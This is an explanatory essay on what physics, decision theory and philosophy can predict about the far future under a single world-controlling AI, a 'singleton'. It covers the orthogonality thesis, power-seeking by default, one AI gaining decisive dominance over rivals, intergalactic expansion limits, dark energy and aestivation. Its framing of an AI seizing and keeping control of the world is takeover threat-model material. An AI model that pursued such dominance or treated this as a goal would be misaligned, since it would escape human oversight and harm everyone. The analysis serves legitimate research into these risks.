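# What general theory can say about the long-run outcome under a single dominant AI

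## What is being asked, and the ideas the arguments rely on

A dominant AI is an AI system that controls the world and has no rival strong enough to displace it. No such system exists, and nobody knows what one would want. Even so, writers in physics, evolutionary theory, economics, game theory and the philosophy of AI have argued about what would happen to the world under one over millions or billions of years. An AI that wanted to protect forests would presumably produce a quite different future from one that wanted to count sand, so it might seem impossible to predict the outcome without knowing what the AI wants.

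The length of time is less of an obstacle than it looks. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) points out that the far future can be easier to predict than the near future. Someone may not know where a traveller will be an hour after she sets out, but still know that she will have arrived by the fifth hour. That prediction depends on knowing her destination, and we don't know the destination of a dominant AI. General theory has to work from other facts, comparable to how fast anyone can travel and what a person needs on almost any journey.

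### The singleton

A world under one ruler of this kind is called a singleton, after the set-theory term for a set with only one member. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent internal or external threats to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human), provided that nothing else could thwart its plans. Bostrom also allows for a moral code that everyone follows, if the code coordinates its followers well enough.

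According to Bostrom, all these singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems. In a coordination problem, each party acts sensibly from its own point of view, but together they produce a result that none of them wanted. The standard example is two states that each arm only because the other is arming. Bostrom's other examples are a race to colonise space that uses up the resources the racers wanted, and evolutionary pressures that push a population towards a bad outcome. A singleton could counter those pressures by changing which traits lead to success.

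History is a poor guide to how an agency without competitors would behave, because much of what states, firms and animals do is a response to competitors. For example, a government that builds missiles because its neighbour builds them would lose that reason if it were the only government. History is also a poor guide to what would happen if such an agency failed. When a state stagnates today, other states may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and better ideas may arrive from abroad. As Bostrom notes, a bad singleton would have no neighbours, so none of this could happen.

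The definition is also looser than the word suggests. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach. Many singletons could exist at once if they were too far apart to affect one another. A singleton could also contain many different agents with goals of their own, as a liberal democracy does. Whether an AI with many parts would stay united is a separate question. Bostrom also warns against assuming that a singleton would be rigid and tend to enlarge its own powers, as a large bureaucracy does. Anyone who predicts that a dominant AI would expand therefore needs an argument based on its goals or its situation.

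The arguments about the long run assume a dominant AI, and whether one will arise is a separate dispute. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a dominance doctrine, whose adherents expect the first developer of superintelligence to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Bostrom thought it "more likely true than not" that a singleton of some kind would arise. In *AI*, the technology commentator Michael Parekh (2026) expects billions of AI agents to negotiate on behalf of different people, and considers a takeover by any one of them a remote possibility.

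Attempts to model the question have so far identified what the outcome depends on, but not which outcome to expect. In the simplest model in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's *The Polarity Problem*, one AI ends up alone if it can prepare an attack before its nearest rival can catch up and prepare a defence. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, simulated two competing economies and found that an early lead in AI could either fade or compound into lasting dominance, depending on how strongly the gains from the lead reinforced it.

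### Goals, utility and discounting

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with something else. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives deliberately odd examples of final goals an AI could have: counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the digits of pi forever, or making as many paperclips as possible. His example of an instrumental goal is filing a tax return. Hardly anyone values the completed form, but people with very different aims fill it in because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with nearly all of those aims.

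The tax return example shows how much instrumental goals depend on circumstances. If there were no tax authority, the goal of filing a return would disappear, but the final goals behind it would not change. The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. Humans usually value their own survival for its own sake, whereas an AI might want to survive only to keep calculating pi. Instrumental convergence is the further claim that nearly all capable agents would share certain instrumental goals, such as survival and resources, and it needs a separate argument.

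Economists and decision theorists describe an agent's preferences with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. The agent prefers the option with the highest expected number, which is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each one is:

expected utility of option *a* = Σ (probability of outcome *o*, given *a*) × (utility of *o*)

Suppose an AI maximises expected utility, and its utility equals the number of paperclips in existence, starting from none. Offered either 100 paperclips for certain or an even chance of 300 or nothing, it takes the gamble, because the gamble's expected utility is 150, compared with 100 for the certain option. A second AI, whose utility is the square root of the number of paperclips, also always prefers more paperclips to fewer, but it takes the certain 100, because that gives it a utility of 10 and the gamble's expected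 utility is about 8.7. So knowing that an AI wants paperclips may not be enough to predict its behaviour, which also depends on how its utility increases with their number.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, doubts that a real agent could have a realistic utility function, because so many variables interact in an open environment that no physical computer could work out and evaluate every possible outcome. Following the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, Heylighen describes real goal-seeking as keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits. This is a serious objection to arguments that need an agent to calculate the exact optimum, but a much weaker one to arguments that need only rough and steady preferences. For example, a chess program cannot examine every possible game, but its opponent can still safely predict that it will not give away its queen for nothing.

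Arguments about the long run also need a way to compare benefits at different dates. An agent's discount rate measures how much less it values a benefit for each year of delay. An AI with a discount rate of 5 percent values 105 paperclips next year as much as 100 today. If its discount rate were zero, it would value a paperclip in a billion years as much as one today.

### The orthogonality thesis

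The orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom formulates it, holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. If this is right, we cannot assume that a sufficiently intelligent system would want sensible things. A machine could surpass every human scientist and strategist and care only about accurately counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. His basic reason for the thesis is that a search for the best plan can serve any goal. He admits some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

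The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which AIs could exist. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns that many people hear "orthogonal" as the statistical term for "uncorrelated", which would make it a far stronger claim about the AIs that people are likely to build. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes a strong form, which says that an intelligent agent with a strange goal involves no extra difficulty beyond working out how to achieve that goal. He observes that if aliens paid a million dollars for every paperclip, humans would have no special intellectual trouble working out how to make a great many.

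The main philosophical objections try to show that intelligence leads to morality. One argues that moral reasoning draws on the same abilities as other reasoning, so a superintelligence should be good at it and should see that making paperclips is not a worthwhile goal. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, grants the ability but denies that it brings the motivation to act morally. An agent that wants only paperclips may understand that its goal is bad, but giving up the goal would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it has no reason to do so.

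The other objection combines the view that objective moral truths exist with the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is thereby motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey, about 65 percent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards the first view, and about 41 percent accepted or leaned towards the second. If both are true, a superintelligence that discovered the moral truths would be motivated to follow them. Dung replies that the second view is about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. A machine could state correctly that killing is wrong and then kill. A philosopher who holds the second view would conclude only that the machine had not been making genuine moral judgements, which would not protect anyone.

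In his replies, Dung defends the possibility of a superintelligence with bad goals but leaves open how likely one is. He considers it unsettled whether training for just any goal could produce the wide competence that a superintelligence needs. Heylighen thinks the thesis fails altogether for large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. He argues that they absorb human values along with knowledge from human writing, and that these values let them pick out what is relevant from an unmanageable number of possibilities. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* grants that strange combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, but argues that among agents that arise, improve themselves and compete, those whose goals favour more intelligence have an advantage. Since a dominant AI has no competitors, this argument applies most directly to the period before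 one takes control, when that advantage might affect which kind of AI wins.

The long run under a dominant AI would mostly be easier to predict if the orthogonality thesis failed, because an observer could infer something about the AI's goals from its intelligence or its training on human text. The thesis only rules out that shortcut. Bostrom lists three ways to predict what a superintelligence would do: from what its designers intended, if they succeeded; from the human mind it was copied from, if there was one; and from instrumental reasons that hold for a wide range of final goals. Without knowledge of the designers or the copied mind, an observer can rely only on the instrumental reasons and the limits physics sets for every agent.

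### Three strengths of constraint

Knowledge about the long-run outcome can be useful even if it falls well short of a forecast. Bostrom considers the future predictable to some degree if we can rule out even one scenario or have reason to think some outcomes more probable than others, and he also allows for conditional predictions. A constraint on the future can therefore be that an outcome is impossible, that it is unlikely for most goals, or that it follows only if some stated condition holds.

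Imagine a traveller at a railway station whose destination nobody else knows. If no train runs faster than 300 kilometres an hour, she cannot be 1,000 kilometres away by rail within the hour. She is unlikely to throw away her money, since it is useful on almost any journey. If the last train leaves without her and there is no other way out of town, she will spend the night there.

These claims are open to different objections. The claim of impossibility covers every destination she might have in mind. To refute it, a critic has to show that the limit is wrong or that there is a way around it, such as using a nearby airport.

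A claim about most goals depends on what "most" means. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) discusses a "default tendency" among agents with most possible final goals. From this it concludes only that the makers of a very capable AI should not be extremely confident, before releasing it, that it lacks the tendency. This caution is appropriate because nobody picks an AI's goals at random. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, but hardly any books are, because authors choose which strings to write. A fact about most possible goals gives a probability about an actual AI only when combined with a premise about how that AI got its goal.

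A conditional claim can be correct while the outcome remains doubtful. For example, if an outcome requires three independent conditions, each 80 percent likely, the chance that all three hold is about 51 percent.

### Three questions for each argument

There are therefore three questions to answer about each of the seven arguments below. Which outcomes does it rule out, and with which of the three strengths? Which premise would the conclusion fail without? How much does the conclusion change if that premise changes?

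The last question can separate arguments that look equally convincing at first. Suppose the trains run at 600 kilometres an hour instead of 300. The circle within which the traveller must be after an hour then has twice the radius and four times the area, but she is still somewhere inside it. Now suppose instead that she has taken a vow of poverty and came to the station to get rid of her money. The prediction about her purse then fails completely, and the observer could not have foreseen this from anything about the trains.

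## How far one civilisation could spread, and how long growth could last

Physical limits would apply to a dominant AI whatever its goals. Because nothing travels faster than light and the space between distant galaxies is expanding, a civilisation starting from Earth could only ever reach a limited region of the universe. Its energy use therefore could not keep growing by a steady percentage forever. The boundary of that region would hardly matter, though, if travel between galaxies were so difficult that no civilisation could get near it.

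### The cost of reaching other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimated what it would take to send a self-copying machine to every reachable galaxy. They considered equipment that known physics allows but nobody can build yet. They assumed that humans will eventually be able to do deliberately whatever nature already does, and that machines will eventually be able to do any task on their own. They therefore counted self-copying machines and AI as achievable, since bacteria copy themselves and brains think. Asking about a dominant AI already assumes that such an AI can be built.

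The cargo is a single replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid or planet, gathers material and builds copies of itself and anything else the project needs. Armstrong and Sandberg assume it weighs 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. For comparison, they note that the smallest acorns weigh about a gram, and an acorn is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a factory for more acorns. The replicator's instructions would take little room, since a gram of DNA holds nearly 10²¹ bits. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a 1980 design for a self-copying probe that used far more conservative technology.

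A launcher that stays at home can accelerate the probe, so the probe needs no fuel to depart. It does need fuel to stop. The relativistic rocket equation gives the amount:

v = c × tanh( k × ln(m₀ / m₁) )

Here v is the speed the probe has to lose, c is the speed of light, and m₀ and m₁ are the probe's mass before and after braking. k is roughly the exhaust speed as a fraction of c, which is about 0.04 for nuclear fission, 0.08 for fusion and 0.57 for matter and antimatter. Because tanh never exceeds 1, v stays below c.

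To stop a 30-gram replicator from half the speed of light, a fission rocket must start about a million times heavier than its cargo, so the probe weighs 31 tonnes. Stopping from 80 percent of light speed squares that ratio, which would raise the probe's weight to 32 million tonnes. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore use fission only for the slowest probes, fusion for those at 80 percent of light speed and antimatter for those at 99 percent.

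At such speeds, hitting a speck of dust can release as much energy as a bomb. They assume that a probe can survive an impact with the energy of a grenade, but that any larger impact would destroy it. Based on an estimate of the dust between galaxies, they calculate that about 31 probes would have to be launched at 99 percent of light speed for one to reach the most distant target, and they allow for 40. At the lower speeds, they allow for two probes per galaxy.

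The launches need a great deal of energy, which would come from a swarm of solar collectors around the sun. Armstrong and Sandberg propose building the swarm from Mercury. Half the planet's mass, spread over a sphere the size of Mercury's orbit, comes to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, enough for an iron sheet half a millimetre thick. Their plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface. Collectors turn a third of the sunlight they catch into useful power, and a tenth of that power lifts material off the planet. Each batch of material takes five years to become working collectors, which then power the removal of more material.

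On these figures, a square metre of collector can lift enough material in five years to make roughly 670 more. Six such rounds would turn one square kilometre of collector into a complete swarm. In Armstrong and Sandberg's more detailed calculation, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. Even if each round were ten times less productive, the work would take only about 16 years longer.

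| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Fuel for stopping | Probe mass at launch | Farthest reach, in today's distances | Galaxies within reach | Launch time using the whole swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Fission | 35 tonnes | 4.0 billion light years | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 7.6 billion light years | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 13.3 billion light years | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours |

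The "six hours" in the title comes from the fusion probes. Two for each of 762 million galaxies makes 1.52 billion probes, and together they need 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules of kinetic energy. The sun gives out 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, of which the collectors deliver a third, and the launcher wastes half of what it receives:

1.37 × 10³⁰ J ÷ (3.8 × 10²⁶ W × ⅓ × ½) ≈ 21,600 seconds = 6 hours

With the 500-tonne replicator, the time rises in proportion, to 11,400 years, which is still short compared with journeys lasting billions of years. On arrival, the replicators would build new swarms and send probes to individual stars, so two or three generations of machines would be enough to reach nearly every star.

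Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust the most vulnerable. They assume their fission rocket extracts 90 percent of the energy theoretically available from its uranium, while they say current reactor designs could extract somewhat over 50 percent. At 50 percent, the rocket equation gives a probe of about 3,400 tonnes instead of 31. Launching all the fission probes would take two days of solar output instead of half an hour, so a hundredfold error in the probe's mass makes little difference to the conclusion.

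Dust could matter more, because the number of probes needed rises exponentially with its density. With ten times as much dust, the number needed for the most distant galaxies would rise from 31 to about 700 trillion. Armstrong and Sandberg say that travel beyond our small group of galaxies would then become problematic. Their formula seems to give a much smaller increase for slower probes, from fewer than two per galaxy to at most about a thousand. Heavy dust would therefore limit the probes' speed, and so the number of galaxies they could reach, before it made the journey impossible. Dust is thicker inside the Milky Way, so the probes might have to start from staging points outside it.

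Some other assumptions are harder to quantify. Nobody has shown that a machine can lie dormant for billions of years and then work, or that 30 grams is enough for a replicator that has to cope with an unfamiliar asteroid. Armstrong and Sandberg also run the calculation backwards and find that civilisations in about 2.6 million galaxies could have reached us if they had set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light. We see no sign that any did. This may mean that spreading is harder than the calculation suggests, but we would equally expect to see no sign of them if technological civilisations were extremely rare.

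Based on this calculation, distance may not confine a dominant AI to the solar system. Whether it would want to leave depends on its goals.

### The affectable universe

A civilisation cannot spread faster than light, however good its engineering. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) defines the affectable universe as the region that a light signal sent from Earth today could ever reach, a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years. Nothing done on Earth from now on can affect anything outside it.

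It may seem odd that light, with unlimited time, can reach only a limited distance. The reason is that space stretches while the light travels. Imagine a map that shows where the galaxies are now. As space expands, every light year of travel covers less of this map. In the standard theory of cosmology, the distances between far-off galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years. If they did so from today, light would cover 8.7 billion light years of the map in the first 12 billion years, half as much in the next 12 billion, then a quarter, and so on. The total never exceeds 17.3 billion light years. The exact formula is

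radius = ∫ c dt / a(t), from now to the infinite future

where a(t), the scale factor, is the size of distances at time t compared with today. Ord's figure of 16.5 billion is slightly lower than 17.3 billion because space is at present expanding a little faster, in proportion, than it will in the long run.

We can see much farther than we can ever go. The observable universe has a radius of 46.4 billion light years, because the light now arriving from its edge set out when everything was much closer together. The region we can still reach has a radius of 16.5 billion light years. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, and (16.5 ÷ 46.4)³ is about 0.045, so less than 5 percent of the galaxies we can see are still within reach, or about 20 billion out of 400 billion. The reachable region is shrinking, though only by about one part in five billion of its volume each year.

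A spacecraft that kept up half the speed of light would travel half as far as light and so reach an eighth as many galaxies. At a tenth of light speed, it would reach a thousandth as many. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes reach fewer galaxies than this because they coast. The expansion of space gradually slows a coasting object relative to the galaxies it passes, and Ord notes that this can cut its reach by up to half. To keep up its speed, a craft would have to accelerate continuously or stop along the way and relaunch. Ord also assumes that galaxies are more densely packed, which is the other reason his total of 20 billion is so much higher than the 4.13 billion in the table.

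The useful region is smaller still for an AI that wants to govern what it has settled. A probe can reach the edge of the affectable universe, but once it is more than halfway there, beyond 8.2 billion light years, neither it nor any message from it can ever get back. The sphere within that distance contains about 2 billion galaxies and has an eighth of the affectable universe's volume.

Eventually, a civilisation will be unable to reach galaxies outside its own group. Gravity holds some galaxies together in groups and clusters, but the expansion of the universe carries these groups away from one another. The Milky Way belongs to the Local Group, which has 55 known members. Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years, light leaving one group will no longer be able to reach the next. Earlier estimates were 100 or 175 billion years. A spacecraft limited to 2 percent of light speed would have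 to leave the Local Group within about 80 billion years to reach another group.

Ord calls the time before the groups of galaxies lose contact the era of connection, and the time after it the era of isolation. The second would be much longer, since the smallest stars burn for trillions of years and other sources of energy could last longer still. An AI that had spread across many groups would then exist as billions of separate powers, unable to exchange even a signal. By Bostrom's definition, they would be many singletons. A central ruler that wanted to settle something for all the groups would have to do so before they lost contact.

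This is a claim about what is impossible, and it doesn't predict what an AI would do inside the sphere. It holds only if the speed of light is a true limit and space keeps expanding at an accelerating rate.

### The ceiling on growth

The speed of light also limits how quickly resources can grow. After t years, an AI that spread in all directions at light speed, c, would have reached everything in a sphere of radius ct, which has a volume of (4/3)π(ct)³. If matter is spread evenly, the resources within reach grow with the cube of time. The expansion of space slows this growth, so the cube is an upper limit.

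Something that grows with the cube of time grows by a smaller percentage every year. The yearly rate after t years is 3/t, which is 0.3 percent after a thousand years and 0.0003 percent after a million. A quantity that grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year, must therefore eventually overtake it.

It does so surprisingly soon. Suppose an AI uses the entire output of one star and increases its energy use by 2 percent a year. Ord estimates that the affectable universe contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. The time it takes to need the output of 10²¹ stars is

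ln(10²¹) ÷ ln(1.02) ≈ 2,440 years

Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is 2.5 million light years away, and light covers about a thousandth of that distance in 2,440 years. The AI would need the energy of nearly every star it could ever reach before it had explored more than a small part of the Milky Way.

The same arithmetic can start from humanity's present power use, which Ord puts at about 12 trillion watts. He extends the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power available to them, to include the affectable universe. The table shows when growth of 2 percent a year would reach each level, and how long light would take to get there.

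| Source of power | Watts | Years of 2% growth from today | Time light needs to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight falling on Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 490 | Already here |
| The whole output of the sun | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1,570 | Minutes |
| All the stars of the Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | 2,850 | About 75,000 years |
| All the stars of the affectable universe | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 3,900 | 60 billion years for 90% of the galaxies |

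The speed of light would allow growth at this rate until the AI was using the whole sun. Growth would have to slow down during the following 1,300 years, because the rest of the galaxy would still be too far away.

Neither slower growth nor better technology would let energy use keep growing exponentially for long on cosmic timescales. With growth of only 0.1 percent a year, a civilisation using the output of one star would need that of 10²¹ stars in about 48,000 years, when light would have travelled 2 percent of the way to Andromeda. Better technology might extract far more energy from each star. Ord notes that stars radiate less than 0.1 percent of their mass as light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 percent. At 2 percent annual growth, however, a thousandfold improvement would allow only 350 more years of growth. An economy growing at that rate from today's level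 would, in about 5,750 years, use as much energy every year as the total mass-energy of the affectable universe, which Ord puts at around 10⁷⁰ joules.

Dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, would allow only very slow growth even if an AI could extract it, which nobody knows how to do. In the standard theory, its density stays the same as space expands, so the total amount keeps growing. If an AI used all the dark energy in the expanding volume, its supply would increase by about 0.00000002 percent a year.

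Economic value could perhaps keep growing even after energy use reached a limit. People pay more for a better song or a better medicine, and neither necessarily takes more energy to produce than a worse one. Much of what counts as growth consists of improvements like these.

The reply is that value would have to become almost completely independent of energy. If energy use stayed constant while value grew by 2 percent a year, each joule would have to yield 10²¹ times as much value after 2,440 years. Some technologies have little room to improve. A good electric motor already turns more than 90 percent of its electricity into motion, so no future motor can be twice as efficient. Thought and computation also need energy, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy at any given temperature. After such growth, the entire energy supply would also be strangely cheap, costing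 next to nothing compared with everything else even though all other activity would stop without it.

This reply makes endless growth in value implausible but doesn't prove it impossible, because value depends on what someone wants. If an AI's utility doubled with each extra paperclip, and it made one paperclip a year from a fixed supply of energy, its utility would grow by 100 percent a year until the supply ran out. The limit on growth is therefore firm for physical things such as energy, machines and living beings. For economic value or utility, it also depends on the premise that an agent can get only so much value from a given quantity of matter and energy.

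### If dark energy is changing

Ord's distances rely on the standard theory, known as ΛCDM, in which dark energy has a constant density. He warned in 2021 that this was not settled science. Cosmologists describe the alternatives with a number called w, which is the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density. A constant density corresponds to w = −1. If w is higher, dark energy thins out as space expands, and if it is lower, dark energy becomes denser. What matters for the limits is how it behaves in the long run:

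| Long-run behaviour of dark energy | Effect on the limits |
|---|---|
| Constant density (w = −1) | Radius of 16.5 billion light years; groups isolated after about 150 billion years |
| Thins out slowly (w between −1 and −⅓) | Expansion still accelerates and the number of reachable galaxies is still finite |
| Thins out faster (w above −⅓) | No finite limit on the number of reachable galaxies |
| Becomes denser (w below −1) | A "Big Rip": expansion tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms at a finite date |
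| Energy density becomes negative | Expansion stops and reverses, and the universe collapses |

Ord doubts that a civilisation would have infinite resources even if there were no limit on how far it could travel. Most matter may have decayed by the time it arrived, and other civilisations might have claimed the rest.

The main evidence that dark energy is changing comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which is mapping millions of galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left a pattern in the spacing of galaxies. Astronomers know how large the pattern should be, so they can use its apparent size at different distances to work out how fast space was expanding at different times. They combine this with measurements of the afterglow of the Big Bang and of exploding stars called Type Ia supernovae, whose brightness indicates their distance.

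*Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results. Combined with the other data, DESI's first release in 2024 favoured changing dark energy at 2.5 to 3.9 sigma, depending on the supernova sample. The second release raised the top figure to 4.2 sigma. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a discrepancy that large about once in 37,000 tries. The fits suggest that w was below −1 in the past and is above −1 today.

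The evidence has since weakened. The Dark Energy Survey, a separate project, recalibrated the supernova sample behind the highest figure. *Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports that this lowered the figure from 4.2 to 3.2 sigma, or about one chance in 700. *SPT-3G D1* (2026), an analysis of South Pole Telescope data, reports that two of the three main supernova samples now give less than 3 sigma. *Probing Dynamical Dark Energy with Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Cosmic Shear* (Mukherjee and More, late November 2026) reports 2.4 sigma after leaving out data on the afterglow of the Big Bang and adding measurements of how gravity distorts the images of galaxies.

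But the signal has not gone away. *A Unified Tracer Analysis of DESI DR2 Baryon Acoustic Oscillations* (2026) regrouped DESI's galaxies and still found 3.3 to 3.4 sigma, so the original grouping does not explain it. *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (2026) finds the evidence convincing even after the recalibration. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the Dark Energy Survey's final results do not quite fit the standard theory either.

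If dark energy is thinning out, its future depends on what it is, and models differ on that. Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025), in *The Lifespan of our Universe*, propose that it combines a field of extremely light particles, whose energy is now declining, with a negative constant. As the field fades, the constant becomes dominant. With the values that best fit the data, the universe would stop expanding in about 11 billion years, when cosmic distances are 1.69 times what they are today, and collapse about 9 billion years later. Its total lifespan would be 33 billion years, of which 13.8 billion have passed.

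In that universe, time would limit an AI more than distance would. Since distances would never exceed 1.69 times their present values, light could still cover at least 11 billion light years, as measured today, before the end, which is not drastically less than Ord's 16.5 billion. However, the era of isolation would never arrive, and the trillions of years that Ord gives each group of galaxies would shrink to 20 billion at most. A probe that travelled for 15 billion years would have at most 5 billion left at its destination.

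The date is much less certain than it sounds, because Luu and colleagues acknowledge that widely different values of their constant fit the data, and they relied on a supernova sample that the Dark Energy Survey has since recalibrated.

*Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas, November 2026) estimates the probability that the universe will collapse, but not when. In its model, dark energy behaves like a ball that rested near the top of a hill for most of cosmic history and recently started to roll towards a valley, with height representing energy. If the valley floor is below zero, expansion dilutes everything else until the total energy density reaches zero, and then space begins to contract. Gialamas finds a 93.8 percent probability that the floor is below zero.

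That figure depends on the model, the older supernova sample, and the range of values he considered plausible beforehand. The best-fitting version of the model has a floor above zero, so it does not lead to collapse. It also requires the ball to start almost exactly at the top of the hill, and nobody has explained why it would. If the universe did collapse, the isolation Ord describes as permanent would be temporary at most, because contraction would bring separated groups back together. How many galaxies an AI could reach, and how long it would have, would depend on when the collapse happened.

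There are good reasons not to discard Ord's figures yet. Turner (2025), in *ΛCDM*, says that the standard theory fits both DESI releases well, and he thinks the evidence against it may disappear as more data arrive. In the best-fitting alternative, dark energy rose to a peak several billion years ago and then fell, which is unlike any known form of energy. The evidence for changing dark energy also depends on the statistical method. *An E-value Reanalysis of DESI's Dynamical Dark Energy Signal* (2026) cites a comparison that accounts for the extra flexibility of a model in which dark energy changes, and this comparison favours constant dark energy by odds of less than two to one.

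Extending the fits into the future is riskier than using them to describe the past. In the usual formula, w changes linearly with the scale factor. With typical best-fit values, w would cross −⅓ when distances are 37 percent larger than today, and expansion would stop accelerating. But cosmologists chose the linear form for convenience, and no theory predicts that w will follow it. Mishra (2026) similarly argues in *Effective Phantom Dark Energy* that an apparent w below −1 may result from a mistaken assumption about gravity or matter, and does not imply that the universe will tear itself apart in a Big Rip. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, calls collapse a "remote possibility", though he also quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans, who is "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected.

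The radius of 16.5 billion light years and the isolation of galaxy groups are therefore provisional. They need adjustment if dark energy thins out slowly, and they no longer hold if it thins out quickly or becomes negative. The ceiling on growth is much more secure. Because nothing travels faster than light, the volume a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and exponential growth eventually outpaces that. Growth of 2 percent a year would reach the ceiling within about 3,000 years, and none of these theories predicts a noticeable change in the expansion of space in so short a time.

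## Whether a dominant AI would spend its resources early or save them

A dominant AI with a large stock of matter and energy would have to decide when to use it. One argument holds that an AI wanting as much computation as possible should wait more than a trillion years, because each joule will then support about 10³⁰ times as much computation. Other researchers dispute the physics, and even if the physics is right, an impatient AI would not want to wait.

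### The price of erasing a bit

The argument starts from Landauer's principle, which says that erasing a bit of information has a minimum cost in energy. Vakili (2026), in *Landauer erasure and horizon information in an expanding universe*, derives it in a few steps from the second law of thermodynamics. Entropy measures how many microscopic states a system might be in, and the second law says that total entropy never falls. A memory cell that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Resetting the cell to 0 reduces its entropy to zero, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k ln 2. If the surroundings are at temperature T, they have to absorb this much heat:

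heat ≥ T × k ln 2 = kT ln 2

The cost is proportional to the temperature, so erasing is cheaper in colder surroundings.

| Surroundings | Temperature | Minimum cost of one bit | Bits erased per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warm room | 300 K | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Background radiation today | 2.7 K | 2.6 × 10⁻²³ J | 3.9 × 10²² |
| Background in the far future | 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ J | 3.9 × 10⁵² |

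The last two rows differ by a factor of 10³⁰. The background radiation is the afterglow of the Big Bang, and it cools as space expands. Once cosmic distances double every 12 billion years, its temperature will halve in the same time. This cooling has a limit. If the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, theory predicts that the horizon around every observer will emit faint radiation at a constant 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K. Reaching that temperature takes about 100 halvings, or 1.2 trillion years, compared with a published estimate of 1.4 trillion.

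A computer can avoid most erasures. It can save every intermediate result, copy out the answer and then run the program backwards, which returns its memory to the starting state. In principle, there is no minimum amount of energy this must use. But heat and stray particles cause errors, and correcting an error means erasing the record of what went wrong. A computer also needs blank memory for new results. Over a long enough time, the number of erasures an AI could perform would limit how much it could compute.

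### The case for waiting

*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) calls the strategy of waiting "aestivation", the word for sleeping through a hot season. The paper proposes it to explain why we see no aliens. Old civilisations may have collected their resources and gone dormant until the universe is colder. The paper treats each civilisation as a singleton in Bostrom's sense, so the reasoning also applies to a dominant AI. The AI would spread out, claim matter, leave machines behind to guard it, and shut down almost everything else.

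A 10³⁰-fold gain would outweigh almost any other improvement. On this reasoning, converting the Earth's mass to energy in the cold era would allow more bit erasures than converting the whole observable universe would today. Letting stars burn in the meantime would also waste little for an AI that could later convert their remaining mass to energy, because stars radiate only a small fraction of their mass.

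The AI would also have to compute slowly, because its own waste heat would warm it. In Sandberg and colleagues' model, the temperature of the machinery rises with the fourth root of the power it uses, so cutting the power by a factor of 10,000 makes it ten times colder and allows ten times as many bit erasures from the same energy. Near the temperature floor, the machinery would need about 100 quadrillion years to cool down after erasing a single bit.

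The full gain is therefore an upper limit. Sandberg and colleagues consider 10⁻⁸ K a more realistic working temperature, because quantum effects would then cause more errors than heat does. At that temperature, each joule would support about 270 million times as much computation as it would today. Even then, the computing would take 10⁴⁴ years with the matter of a supercluster, a vast group of galaxies, and matter may not last that long. If protons decay and the AI has to finish within 10³³ years, it must run at 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K, and the gain falls to a factor of about 360,000. Ord adds that reliable hardware may be impossible at the lowest temperatures.

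The temperature floor depends on dark energy having a constant density. Vakili calculates that the horizon's temperature falls with the rate of expansion and becomes constant only if that rate does. If dark energy thinned out, the floor would keep falling, and an AI might gain by waiting longer. If the universe stopped expanding at 1.69 times its present size, as in Luu and colleagues' model, the background radiation would never be colder than about 1.6 K, so waiting would gain less than a factor of two.

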